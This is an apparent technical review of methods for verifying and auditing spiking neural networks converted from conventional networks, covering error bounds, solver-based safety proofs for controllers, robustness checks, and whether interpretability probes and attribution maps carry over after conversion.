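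The 2ε rule can extend TwoSafe's results from a source network to its converted version, although TwoSafe doesn't compare the two. A threshold of 80% corresponds to a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, and TwoSafe's proof covers every pair of nearby inputs with at least that gap. If conversion changes each score by at most 0.3, a gap of 1.99 in the converted network guarantees a gap of 1.39 in the source network, with the same top class. The converted network therefore has the same property at a threshold of 88%. TwoSafe proved the 80% version for the particle classifier, which has 80 ReLU units, in 58 seconds, so a conversion with that error bound would satisfy the 88% version.

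### Comparing a network with its quantized version

The closest established problem to spiking conversion is quantization, which also replaces continuous activations with a limited set of values. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the difference between a ReLU network and a version that stores its weights and activations as low-precision numbers. The tool first tracks the difference layer by layer. If the resulting bound is too loose, it uses integer programming, in which a solver looks for the best solution to a set of linear conditions, some of whose variables must be whole numbers.

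Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The quantized network accepts whole numbers, from 6 to 12 for one input and from 3 to 9 for the other. The two networks scale these numbers slightly differently, so a small difference exists from the start. For the first hidden unit, the tool then adds up three contributions:

- the input difference multiplied by the quantized weights of 1.25 and −0.25
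- the change in the weights, which were originally 1.2 and −0.2, multiplied by the source network's inputs
- a rounding error of up to 0.125 in either direction

Together they put the difference between −0.194 and 0.133. After the same calculation for the other hidden unit and the output, the final difference lies between −0.245 and 0.118. Ordinary interval arithmetic on each network separately would give a wider range, from −0.354 to 0.330.

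This example is small enough to check all 49 possible input pairs. The largest difference is about 0.152, when the inputs are 6 and 8. If the auditor needed a bound of 0.2, the layer-by-layer analysis would fail to prove it, even though it is true. The integer program is slower, but it can prove such a bound because it represents the rounding and the state of each ReLU unit exactly.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table shows how many of 150 digit-recognition tasks the layer-by-layer analysis proved on its own. Each task combined one of 30 images with one of five error bounds between 1 and 8, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 3 brightness steps out of 255.

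| Hidden layers | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 neurons | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Depth and low precision both make the proof harder. In a broader test that left out the largest network, layer-by-layer analysis proved 60.19% of the tasks. Adding integer programming, with a limit of one hour per task, raised the share of settled tasks to 85.67%. Also using the bounds from the layer-by-layer analysis in the integer program raised it to 88.59%.

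An auditor can't apply the 2ε rule directly to these results, because Zhang and colleagues bound only the score of the predicted class. The rule also needs a bound for every competing class. Even then, an error bound of 1 would require a margin of more than 2.

The bit widths give a rough idea of what to expect for spiking networks. A 4-bit activation has 16 possible values, the same number as a spiking neuron's rate over 15 timesteps. Matching an 8-bit activation would take 255 timesteps. Converted networks that run for 4 to 32 timesteps are therefore closer to the left side of the table, where the method proved least, and they also have unevenness error.

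### What a checker for converted networks would need

As published, none of these methods can compare a source network with its converted network. The SMT encoding covers ReLU and one other simple activation, and QEBVerif takes a ReLU network and its low-precision version. Athavale and colleagues note that VeryDiff supports only pairs whose second network has modified weights or polynomial approximations of its activations.

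An SMT encoding would need a copy of every spiking neuron for each timestep. Each copy would either spike, which subtracts the threshold, or not spike, and then pass its remaining potential to the next copy. Each threshold check is a floor operation that divides the potential by θ, rounds down and limits the result to 0 or 1. The particle classifier with 80 ReLU units has 80 either-or choices as a conventional network, but 2,560 as a spiking network with 32 timesteps. A solver that has to check many combinations of these choices would quickly run out of time.

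Calculating ranges takes less computation, but a careless version loses almost all the information. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 and a potential that starts at zero receives a constant input somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42. It certainly spikes at timestep 3. At timestep 5, its potential before the threshold check is between 0.90 and 1.10, so it may or may not spike, and afterwards the potential could be close to 0 or close to 1. If the checker keeps only the range from 0 to 1, it can't determine whether the neuron spikes at any later timestep. After ten timesteps, it can only bound the spike count between one and seven.

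The layer identity fixes this. The total input is between 3.8 and 4.2, and the final potential is at least 0 and below 1, so the neuron spiked three or four times. A differential zonotope for conversion could therefore include the residual potential as an extra unknown in each neuron, much as QEBVerif includes rounding error. This resembles the layer-wise error bounds discussed earlier, but it would also let errors from different neurons cancel where they depend on the same input.

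The checker would still have to bound the final potential, which in deeper layers depends on the order of the spikes. In the arrival-order example, the correct output was 0.4, but the neuron could produce anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A checker given only the firing rates would have to allow for an error between −0.2 and 0.4 in that one neuron. On a clocked chip, a checker can rule out orders that never occur by following every timestep.

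Exact conversions avoid most of this work. If the spiking neurons reproduce a quantized activation whatever the order of their inputs, the auditor can ignore the timesteps and compare two conventional networks, one with ReLU units and one with staircase activations. QEBVerif would need some adaptation, because methods such as PASCAL learn their thresholds and retrain the weights. The task would also be harder in one respect than QEBVerif's 4-bit tests, because a network with L = 4 has only five activation values.

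### Comparing outputs on a sample

Conversion software can offer a much quicker check by running both networks on a sample of inputs and comparing their outputs. This check works for networks of any size and includes the real effects of spike order. It can also compare the networks layer by layer, which helps the engineer find a wrong threshold or a missing bias.

The largest difference found in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, while a proof gives an upper bound. In the QEBVerif example, the nine inputs nearest the centre of the region differ by at most 0.067, less than half of the true maximum of 0.152. The proved bound of 0.245 is higher than the true maximum, but safe to use. Checking all 49 inputs would give the exact maximum, but checking every input is impossible in realistic cases. An image with 784 pixels, each with seven possible values, has 7⁷⁸⁴ versions, a number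 with 663 digits.

Testing a fine grid of inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a spiking network's output can jump between any two grid points. For two ReLU networks, Lipschitz bounds limit how much the difference can grow between neighbouring points, so testing a fine enough grid can prove that they agree closely.

If two classifiers agree on 10,000 inputs drawn independently at random from the same source, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from that source. For a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds, that rate would still allow about 54 disagreements an hour. The estimate doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker or conditions missing from the sample.

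Sampling is most useful before the auditor attempts a proof. If the source network's margin is 0.9 and the sample contains a score error of 0.5, ε must be at least 0.5, so 2ε exceeds the margin and the 2ε rule cannot be satisfied. The auditor can then ask for more timesteps, bound the error in the score gap directly, or verify the converted network on its own.

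## Verifying the converted network itself

If an auditor cannot bound the conversion error tightly enough, the remaining option is to prove the safety property on the spiking network directly. Gupta and colleagues did this for five small controllers. They computed each source controller's output range with the verification tool POLAR-Express and used it as the safe range. They then looked for the smallest number of timesteps, T, at which the converted controller was accurate and provably stayed within that range.

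The controllers come from verification competitions in 2019 and 2022. Three control pendulums, and the other two are adaptive cruise controllers, which adjust a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Gupta and colleagues converted them with the Nengo simulator.

### Spikes with a size

The neuron in these experiments can send a spike of any whole-number size. With a threshold of 1 and no leak, it works as follows:

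- u(t) = P(t−1) + weighted input at timestep t
- A(t) = ⌊max(0, u(t))⌋
- P(t) = u(t) − A(t)

P is the membrane potential carried forward and A is the size of the spike. A potential of 4.6 produces a spike of size 4 and leaves 0.6 in the membrane. The output neuron averages its weighted input over the T timesteps instead of spiking.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, 5 and 2, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the second has −0.1 and 0.5, and the output adds their spikes. A ReLU network with these weights would compute 4.6 + 0.5 = 5.1.

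| Timestep | First neuron's potential | Spike size | Second neuron's potential | Spike size | Sum of spikes | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

After six timesteps the output is 0.1 too low, because the first neuron still holds 0.6. The output would reach 5.1 at timestep 10.

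Sized spikes remove clipping error, since a neuron can always send all the whole units it holds, but they can make unevenness error worse. In the earlier arrival-order example, with the positive input first, a neuron with sized spikes sends a spike of size 2 at each of the first three timesteps. Its output is 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary spiking neuron and 0.4 for the ReLU unit. A proof about a neuron with sized spikes applies only to chips that can attach a number to each spike.

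### The network as a set of constraints

Gupta and colleagues encode the converted network as an integer program, with a separate copy of every neuron for each timestep. The weighted sums are already linear, but the maximum and the rounding need extra variables.

For the maximum, the encoding adds a switch, q, which is either 0 or 1, and a large constant, M. The result, x, must satisfy:

- x ≥ u and x ≥ 0
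- x ≤ u + M·q
- x ≤ M·(1 − q)

If q = 0, the conditions force x to equal u, and if q = 1, they force it to be zero. For the rounding, the spike size A must be a whole number with

A ≤ x and A + 1 ≥ x + ε

where ε is a tiny positive number. If x is 4.6, only A = 4 satisfies both conditions.

The paper gives ε as minus infinity, which is presumably a mistake, because the second condition would then have no effect and a neuron could hold back any number of spikes. A positive ε has a small drawback, because no value of A satisfies both conditions when x is below a whole number by less than ε. The proof therefore leaves out any input that leads to such a potential.

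Gupta and colleagues test the safe range by using the solver Gurobi to search for an input that puts the output at or above the upper limit, and then for one that puts it at or below the lower limit. If neither exists, the controller is safe for every input in the region. The program needs one binary variable and one whole-number variable for each hidden neuron at each timestep. A network with 50 hidden neurons needs 600 of these variables at T = 6 and 2,000 at T = 20.

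### Cheap tests first

The search starts at T = 1 and goes up to the limit set by the control period. At each T, it runs the source and converted controllers on 5,000 random inputs and calculates the mean squared error. If the error is above the target, the search moves on to the next T. Otherwise it runs the converted controller on 500 random inputs to see whether any output leaves the safe range, and it calls the solver only if none does.

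If the controller can exceed its output limit, the search works out how far its outputs can go, so the developer can decide whether the wider range is acceptable. Asking the solver for the largest output often took too long, so Gupta and colleagues ask a series of yes-or-no questions instead. Starting from an output that broke the limit, they raise a bound in steps of 0.01 until the solver proves that no output reaches it, then narrow it to within 0.001. If the solver runs out of time on a question, the search treats that bound as unproven, so the final figure may be higher than the true maximum.

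### Results on five controllers

The double-pendulum controller mentioned earlier had a target of 0.4 for its mean squared error. It met the target at T = 3, with errors of 0.36 and 0.07 on its two outputs, but was not yet safe. At T = 4, with errors of 0.21 and 0.04, it was provably safe. The main experiments used stricter targets:

| Controller | Hidden neurons | Largest T allowed | Error target | Result |
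|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 10 | 25 | 0.15 | Safe at T = 10 |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 25 | 0.10 | Safe at T = 6 |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 20 | 0.05 | Unsafe at every T from 4 to 20 |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 60 | 5 | 0.002 | Unsafe at T = 3, 4 and 5 |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 100 | 5 | 0.001 | Unsafe at T = 3, 4 and 5 |

The two successful searches took 0.07 and 3.7 seconds. For the other three controllers, the 500 random inputs revealed a violation at every T tested, so the solver was needed only to find the bounds.

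The single pendulum's safe range is −0.78130 to −0.54282. Its output never fell below the lower limit, but it exceeded the upper limit at every T tested. The table shows some of the results.

| T | Mean squared error | Upper bound on output | Excess over the limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0414 | −0.295 | 0.248 | 0.2 s |
| 7 | 0.0069 | −0.485 | 0.058 | 1.7 s |
| 8 | 0.0083 | −0.425 | 0.118 | 2.2 s |
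| 10 | 0.0070 | −0.501 | 0.042 | 68 s |
| 15 | 0.0034 | −0.439 | 0.104 | 320 s |
| 17 | 0.0014 | −0.491 | 0.052 | 4,298 s |
| 19 | 0.0010 | −0.529 | 0.014 | 5,674 s |
| 20 | 0.0010 | −0.510 | 0.032 | 9,963 s |

The mean squared error halved from T = 10 to T = 15, but the excess more than doubled. A developer who chose T = 15 for its better average accuracy would have got a worse bound than at T = 7.

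The larger cruise controller shows the same conflict. Its mean squared error fell from 0.00070 at T = 3 to 0.00024 at T = 5, while its excess over the upper limit grew from 0.031 to 0.063. Solver timeouts may have inflated some of these bounds. For the smaller cruise controller, the excess shrank from 0.115 to 0.068 as T increased.

Verifying the single pendulum took 0.2 seconds at T = 4 but 2 hours and 46 minutes at T = 20. The larger cruise controller took more than six and a half hours at T = 4, although it has only 100 hidden neurons. Image classifiers such as VGG-16 are far too large for this method.

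### What a pass or a failure means

Because the safe range includes no deliberate margin, a converted controller can fail this test without endangering the physical system. At T = 19, the single pendulum exceeded the limit by 6% of the range's width. If the pendulum could tolerate commands up to −0.52, the same calculation would prove the controller safe at T = 19, but not at T = 20. The auditor should therefore take the limits from the physical system where possible. Those limits may also leave enough margin to carry over the source network's result without verifying the spiking network.

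Some accidental margin may exist, because POLAR-Express can overestimate the source controller's output range. That may have helped the two controllers that passed.

The property is also weak in that it limits the commands without checking which command goes with which input. A controller that always sent the same command from the middle of the range would pass. The error target guards against this, but only on average over random inputs.

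Each proof covers a single control step from a limited set of starting conditions. For the linear inverted pendulum, two of the four inputs are fixed at zero. These are probably speeds, which would change as soon as the pendulum moved, so the proof might not even cover the second command. Gupta and colleagues leave verifying the controller together with the physical system to future work.

The limits on T are also uncertain, because they depend on how long a timestep takes. Gupta and colleagues assumed 20 milliseconds, so they allowed the cruise controllers only five timesteps. A faster chip would allow more timesteps, but the verification would probably take longer.

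### Proving that a classifier is robust

Other researchers have verified spiking classifiers, mostly ones trained directly as spiking networks. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) encodes a network for the solver Z3 and checks whether small changes to the input can alter the predicted class. The paper tests the method on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The method turns each input into a random spike train, with larger values producing spikes more often. A small change adds or removes a limited number of these spikes. Gupta and colleagues report that this encoding did not scale to the larger networks in their controllers.

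*Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) uses spike times to reduce the number of possible input changes. Each pixel spikes once, with brighter pixels spiking earlier, and the first output neuron to spike determines the class. An attacker can shift the input spikes by at most Δ timesteps in total.

The comparison of the two encodings used 14 images, five timesteps and Δ = 1. For digit classifiers with 20 hidden neurons, the older encoding took almost 13 hours on average to find each of 12 failures and ran out of time on the other two images. The new encoding settled all 14, taking about 4.7 hours for each robust image and 2.8 hours for each of the others. On pictures of clothing, the older encoding settled only one of the 14 images within about 42 hours, while the new one settled all 14.

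These figures overstate the advantage of the new encoding, because the two methods were tested on different networks and allowed different changes. The networks were also poor classifiers. With 20 hidden neurons, the network used with the older encoding was 61% accurate, and the one used with the new encoding was 79% accurate. The solver's running time still grew exponentially with the number of timesteps.

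Seong and colleagues then dropped the solver and ran the network on every allowed change. A digit image has 784 pixels, so Δ = 1 allows at most 1,568 changed images. Testing them all took about 0.2 seconds per robust image for the 20-neuron network, and about 5 seconds for a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 timesteps. With Δ = 2 there are up to 1.2 million changed images, and the larger network took 29 minutes. With Δ = 3 there could be more than 600 million, which would take about ten days at the same speed.

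The results for the larger network also cover much smaller disturbances. Shifting a spike by one timestep changes a pixel's brightness by a quarter of the full scale when there are five timesteps, but by only 1/255 when there are 256. The fastest proof for the larger network therefore rules out an attack that alters one pixel by one shade of grey. The quantization tests described earlier allowed every pixel to change by up to three shades at once, which creates far too many combinations to test one by one.

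*Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (Das, 2025) applies SMT solving to a related type of network, whose neurons send only the changes in their values between timesteps. Das speeds up the search by first calculating a range for each neuron and giving these ranges to the solver. The tests used sequences of four and eight images of digits, with missing or altered frames.

### Training a network to have provable bounds

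Calculating ranges without a solver takes much less computation. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts two such methods from conventional networks. The simpler one, S-IBP, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network. A neuron must spike if its lowest possible potential reaches the threshold, and cannot spike if its highest stays below it. Otherwise the method allows for both cases. S-CROWN bounds the jump at the threshold with straight lines, which lets it track how the values depend on one another.

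Both methods can handle spikes or real-valued inputs. They limit how many spikes an attacker may change, or how far the attacker may move each real value. The real-valued option fits converted networks whose first layer receives real-valued images.

Range calculations give looser bounds when many neurons may or may not spike, as the earlier example with an input between 0.38 and 0.42 showed. Liang and colleagues therefore use the bounds during training, so the network learns weights that keep them tight. A network converted from a conventional one has not been trained this way, so its bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful. Further training could tighten them, but the new weights would need a new audit.

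*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that encode their inputs as spike rates. If the encoding is random, the same image can produce different spike trains and therefore different answers, so a guarantee about the image has to concern the probability of each class. A converted network that receives the image directly has no such randomness in its input.

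### Calculating probabilities for small circuits

An auditor may want to know how likely an unsafe output is when the hardware has irregular timing or the network shuffles its spikes at random. Probabilistic model checkers compute this likelihood from every state the network can reach and the probability of each transition between states.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) applies the PRISM model checker to circuits of one to three neurons. The neurons fire with a probability that depends on how close their potential is to the threshold, and they need time to recover after each spike. In a circuit where two neurons inhibit each other, PRISM proved that one of them is certain to be silent after the first 100 timesteps. Each of the reported checks took less than 0.4 seconds.

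The number of states grows so fast that even slightly larger circuits are difficult to verify. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks Based on Quotient Abstractions* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) reports 18 states for a single neuron with a recovery period and 362,289 for a chain of four. A circuit of five such neurons exceeded the 2-gigabyte memory limit. Without the recovery period, the chain of four had 6,917 states. The weights ranged from −100 to 100, and rounding them to whole numbers from −3 to 3 reduced this to 88 states. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that PRISM can handle about four neurons in the most detailed model and somewhat more than ten in the simplest ones.

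Rounding the weights can change whether a neuron fires. An input with a weight of 80 is just enough to reach a threshold of 80, but after rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron does not fire. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that the original and rounded neurons make the same decision if the total input is far enough from the threshold. But for a neuron with 20 inputs, as most in the cruise controllers have, the required distance is at least 333, more than three times the largest possible weight. To guarantee the same decision when the input exceeds the threshold by 10, the rounded weights would have to run from −110 to 110, a finer scale than the original, so rounding would no longer reduce the number of states.

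## Whether explanations of internal units carry over

An auditor may explain single units, such as the one that responds to wheels, or combinations of units, such as one that indicates whether a language model treats a statement as true. Findings about combinations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. The strong version applies this to every concept, and the weaker version only to some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports substantial evidence that some representations are not linear.

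To find such a direction, the auditor trains a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, using its own weights, and compares the sum with a threshold. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists earlier work that used probes to study truthfulness and to detect sleeper agents, which are language models with a backdoor. Probes suit this purpose because they don't rely on the model's outputs.

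Conversion links the hidden layers of the two networks as well as their outputs, which matters because similar outputs alone don't ensure that a probe will carry over. In *Conversion of Continuous-Valued Deep Networks to Efficient Event-Driven Networks for Image Classification* (2017), Rueckauer, Lungu and colleagues pair each source unit with one spiking neuron, whose average output approximates the unit's activation. They note that a group of spiking neurons could also represent one unit, in which case the auditor would have to combine their outputs before applying the probe.

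### Reusing a probe

Let a₁ to aₙ be the activations in one layer of the source network, and u₁ to uₙ the probe's weights. With a constant c for the cut-off, the probe computes

p = u₁a₁ + … + uₙaₙ + c

In the converted network, the auditor replaces each activation with the paired neuron's average output. The constant cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so if no average output is off by more than e, then

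change in p ≤ e × (|u₁| + … + |uₙ|)

in either direction. The probe gives the same answer in both networks wherever p is further from zero than this bound.

Suppose a wheel probe reads two first-layer units with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.8, and a positive result means "wheel". For an image with activations of 0.7 and 0.4, the source network gives 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2. In the converted network, thresholds are 1 and potentials start at zero, so each neuron's average output over T time steps falls short of the source activation by less than 1/T. The first neuron's shortfall lowers the probe's result by less than 2/T, and the second's raises it by less than 1/T.

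| T | Average outputs | Probe result | Range the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 and 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.3 to 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.075 | −0.05 to 0.325 |
| 16 | 0.6875 and 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 to 0.2625 |

The probe misses the wheel at four timesteps and finds it at eight, but the bound guarantees this only from ten timesteps onward.

The bound is much weaker in deeper layers. In the earlier three-layer example, the worst-case error in the third layer was 43/T. A probe there with the same weights would need about 645 timesteps to keep its worst-case error within a margin of 0.2.

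An auditor who can read the membrane potentials can use the layer identity to correct the neurons' average outputs. Adding the change in a neuron's potential, divided by T, to its average output gives its average input, and applying ReLU to that gives the activation. At T = 4 the two neurons end with potentials of 0.8 and 0.6, so the corrected values are 0.7 and 0.4, which match the source network. In deeper layers the correction removes only the error that the layer itself adds. The corrected probe also measures what the neurons received, but the next layer gets only the spikes they sent, so the uncorrected result is the relevant one if the audit concerns information that later layers use.

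### Scale, clipping and missing units

Before applying a probe, the auditor has to convert firing rates back to the scale of the source activations. *Activation-Flexible ANN-to-SNN Conversion with Finite-State Markov Neurons* (2026) does this by dividing each spike count by the length of the run and by the layer's scaling factor.

Units are often explained by looking at the images that activate them most, and clipping can undermine this method. In the first layer of one network that Rueckauer and colleagues measured, the 99.9th percentile of the non-zero activations was 6.83 and the maximum was 23.16. If the threshold is set at that percentile, activations of 7 and 23 both produce the maximum firing rate, so the strongest images can no longer be ranked by firing rate.

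Some activations in the source network have no counterpart in the spiking network. Rueckauer and colleagues merge batch normalization into the preceding weights, so a probe trained on activations before normalization has no matching input in the converted network. The auditor should train the probe on activations after the ReLU.

Errors can also tend in one direction. *Strategy and Benchmark for Converting Deep Q-Networks to Event-Driven Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) reports that firing rates in the last layer are usually lower than the source activations because errors accumulate from layer to layer. A probe with mostly positive weights would then miss too many cases. The auditor could use the converted network to adjust the probe's cut-off, but would have to test the new cut-off on fresh examples.

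### Where the pairing weakens

A spiking neuron's average output over the first timesteps is a poor estimate of the paired unit's activation. When Rueckauer and colleagues converted Inception-V3, a deep image classifier, a few large biases and weights disturbed the early firing rates, and deeper layers took longer to settle. To counter this, they held each layer's potentials at zero for ten timesteps per level of depth, in a run of 550. Neurons in the fifth layer would therefore not spike in the first 50 timesteps, and an auditor who divided their spike counts by 550 would get averages about 9% too low.

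Early disturbances can also make a neuron fire when its source unit is off. *MSAT* treats this error separately. An explanation such as "this unit is silent unless the image contains a wheel" may therefore be false after conversion, even if the unit's response to wheels carries over.

Under spike-time coding, all firing rates are the same, so the auditor has to recover each activation from the time of the spike before applying a probe. Timing also matters under rate coding, because shuffling a layer's spikes changed the accuracy of converted networks without changing any spike count in that layer. Two runs can therefore give the same result on a probe of one layer's spike counts but produce different final outputs.

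In a gate-based conversion such as NEXUS, 32 channels each carry one bit of a number, and most neurons inside the arithmetic circuits don't correspond to any unit in the original network. The auditor can assemble the 32 bits into a number and apply the probe to that. A probe on the separate bits would give erratic results, because 0.5 and the next smaller floating-point number differ in 25 of their 32 bits.

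### Attribution methods for spiking networks

An attribution method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Some methods delete part of the input and measure how much the output score falls. If conversion changes the score by at most ε on both the original and the altered input, it changes this fall by at most 2ε. For example, when ε is 0.3, a deletion that lowers the source network's score by 1.0 lowers the converted network's score by at least 0.4.

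Many other methods use gradients, which a spiking neuron lacks because its output jumps. *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) therefore introduces Spike Activation Map (SAM), which uses only spikes. SAM weights each of a neuron's earlier spikes by exp(−γd), where d is the number of timesteps since that spike and γ sets how fast its influence fades. It adds up these weights for each neuron that is spiking now, then sums the results over all channels at each image position. The resulting heatmap is brightest where neurons spike in quick succession.

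In one of the few tests on a converted network, Kim and Panda converted a VGG-11 classifier trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ran it for 500 timesteps. They compared its SAM heatmaps with heatmaps of a conventional network made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. In every layer they compared, the converted network's heatmaps matched the Grad-CAM heatmaps less closely than those of a directly trained spiking network did. Some of the converted network's heatmaps covered only part of the object, and one, for a picture of a bird, marked the wrong region.

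Kim and Panda conclude that directly trained networks are more interpretable, but their comparison changes both the network and the explanation method. Grad-CAM uses the correct label and the gradients, while SAM uses neither. Running a SAM-like activity map on the conventional network would have helped separate the effect of the network from the effect of the method.

SAM itself may also be unreliable. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) tested attribution methods by removing the spikes each ranked highest and measuring the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images encoded as spikes, SAM did worse than a random ranking, and its reversed ranking did better than random. On event-camera recordings, the original ranking did better than the reversed one.

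Bitar and colleagues' methods replace the missing gradient with a smooth approximation. With the better method, restoring about 5% of the spikes brought accuracy back to around 50% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. The heatmaps varied greatly with how the image was encoded as spikes, so an auditor has to use the deployed system's encoding.

In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) also use the network's weights and count the absence of a spike as evidence. They tested the method on networks that infer a person's activity from sensors around the home. They scored explanations of their two-layer network by removing the inputs ranked most important first and averaging the remaining performance, so a lower score is better. The score was 0.170 with absent spikes included, 0.633 without them and 0.655 for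 SAM. The network's balanced accuracy, the average over all activities, was only 51.7%.

Other methods give different kinds of explanation. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that passes spike counts back through the weights to show which parts of an input make it unfamiliar. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, use logic solvers to find sets of pixels large enough to determine the classification of a handwritten digit. Their explanations are guaranteed to contain no completely irrelevant pixels, unlike those from the popular method SHAP.

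Bitar, Nguyen and Kar and their colleagues all trained their spiking networks directly rather than converting them. For a converted network, the simplest check is to run a method that needs only inputs and outputs, such as LIME, on both the original and the converted network and compare the results. This is slow, since LIME took about 50 seconds per heatmap in Bitar and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.026 seconds for their fastest method.

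### Comparing what the layers represent

Researchers have also compared whole layers, mostly with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely two layers match in which pairs of inputs they represent as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared conventional image classifiers with directly trained spiking ones. In a 20-layer network, most layers scored above 0.5 and some nearly 1. Making the network eight times wider raised most layers above 0.8, but in a 164-layer network many scored below 0.2.

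Li and colleagues left out converted networks because these "only contain ANN features" (artificial neural network features). This is a reasonable expectation, but they did not test it.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality*, included a converted network and found that it had low similarity to directly trained spiking networks in every layer. They conclude that conventional and spiking networks learn very different representations. Their networks were small, with hidden layers of 120 and 84 neurons, and classified event-camera recordings of digits. Li and colleagues also found lower similarity on event data, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Neither study compared a converted network with its own source network.

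Even a high CKA score would not justify reusing a probe, because swapping neurons within a layer leaves CKA unchanged but would make the probe apply its weights to the wrong neurons. A low score doesn't rule out reuse either. Both studies treat each timestep as separate data, so two layers with identical spike counts can score below 1 if their spikes come at different times.

In directly trained spiking networks, meaning may also lie in groups of neurons. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examined a spiking network in which each neuron fired only about 0.07 times per image. The activity reliably indicated the image's class only in the rare moments when many related neurons fired together. Averaging over time discards this information about joint firing. The neurons were also not designed to match the units of a conventional network.

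The case for reusing explanations in converted networks therefore rests mainly on the mathematics. *Constructing Accurate and Efficient Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) reports one supporting measurement, that the angle between the outputs of the source and converted networks shrank towards zero as timesteps increased. This covers only the output layer, and the angle would also be zero if every firing rate were half its correct value. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train probes on the source network, apply them to the converted network at several values of T and count how often their answers change.

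### Do existing audit methods fail on neuromorphic systems?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that the problem goes far beyond individual probes. They say audit rules assume fixed weights that an auditor can inspect and training data that the developer can document. Neuromorphic systems may instead learn continuously from their surroundings, so the model soon differs from the one that was audited. Small differences in weights can also change the behaviour of the whole network, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

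Kashif and colleagues argue that existing explanation methods rely on clocked computation, whereas neuromorphic systems are "asynchronous, discrete, and path-dependent". A heatmap would have to relate spikes from millions of neurons at microsecond resolution, and people could not make sense of the result. They propose studying the system's dynamics instead, such as how neurons synchronise and which stable states the network settles into.

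A converted network can be much simpler than a chip that learns and runs without a clock. Suppose its weights are fixed, it runs in synchronous timesteps and it resets every membrane potential before each input. The auditor can then store the weights, document the source network's training data and repeat any run exactly on a chip with deterministic arithmetic. Where a bit-accurate simulator exists, as for Loihi 2, the auditor can also read hidden spikes and potentials that the chip may not expose.

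The converted network is still discrete, and it is still path-dependent within a run because the order of spikes affects the output. But the same input always produces the same order, so the output depends only on the input. Rate coding also reduces each neuron's spikes to one average, so the auditor has as many numbers to interpret as in the source network.

Kashif and colleagues' hardware comparison doesn't involve learning. It shows IBM's NorthPole chip running a language model with 4-bit weights about 73 times more energy-efficiently than a graphics processor. This supports their point that counting operations is a poor way to compare such chips, but an auditor could inspect those weights like any others.

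### What changes with learning or memory

If the converted network learns on the chip, most of the objections to carrying explanations over apply again. Its weights drift away from those of the source network, the error bound no longer holds, and a unit may come to respond to something else. The damage depends on which layers learn. In a network without feedback connections, changing only the last layer leaves every earlier unit as it was, so explanations of those units still hold, although the units' effect on the output may change.

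Kashif and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of weights that change within a given period. A sudden rise could reveal adaptation or tampering. But the measure does not reflect the size or position of each change. Altering ten weights out of a million gives a share of 0.001%, even if those ten decide the output. A low share therefore does not justify trusting an old explanation, and the auditor would need the new weights to check it.

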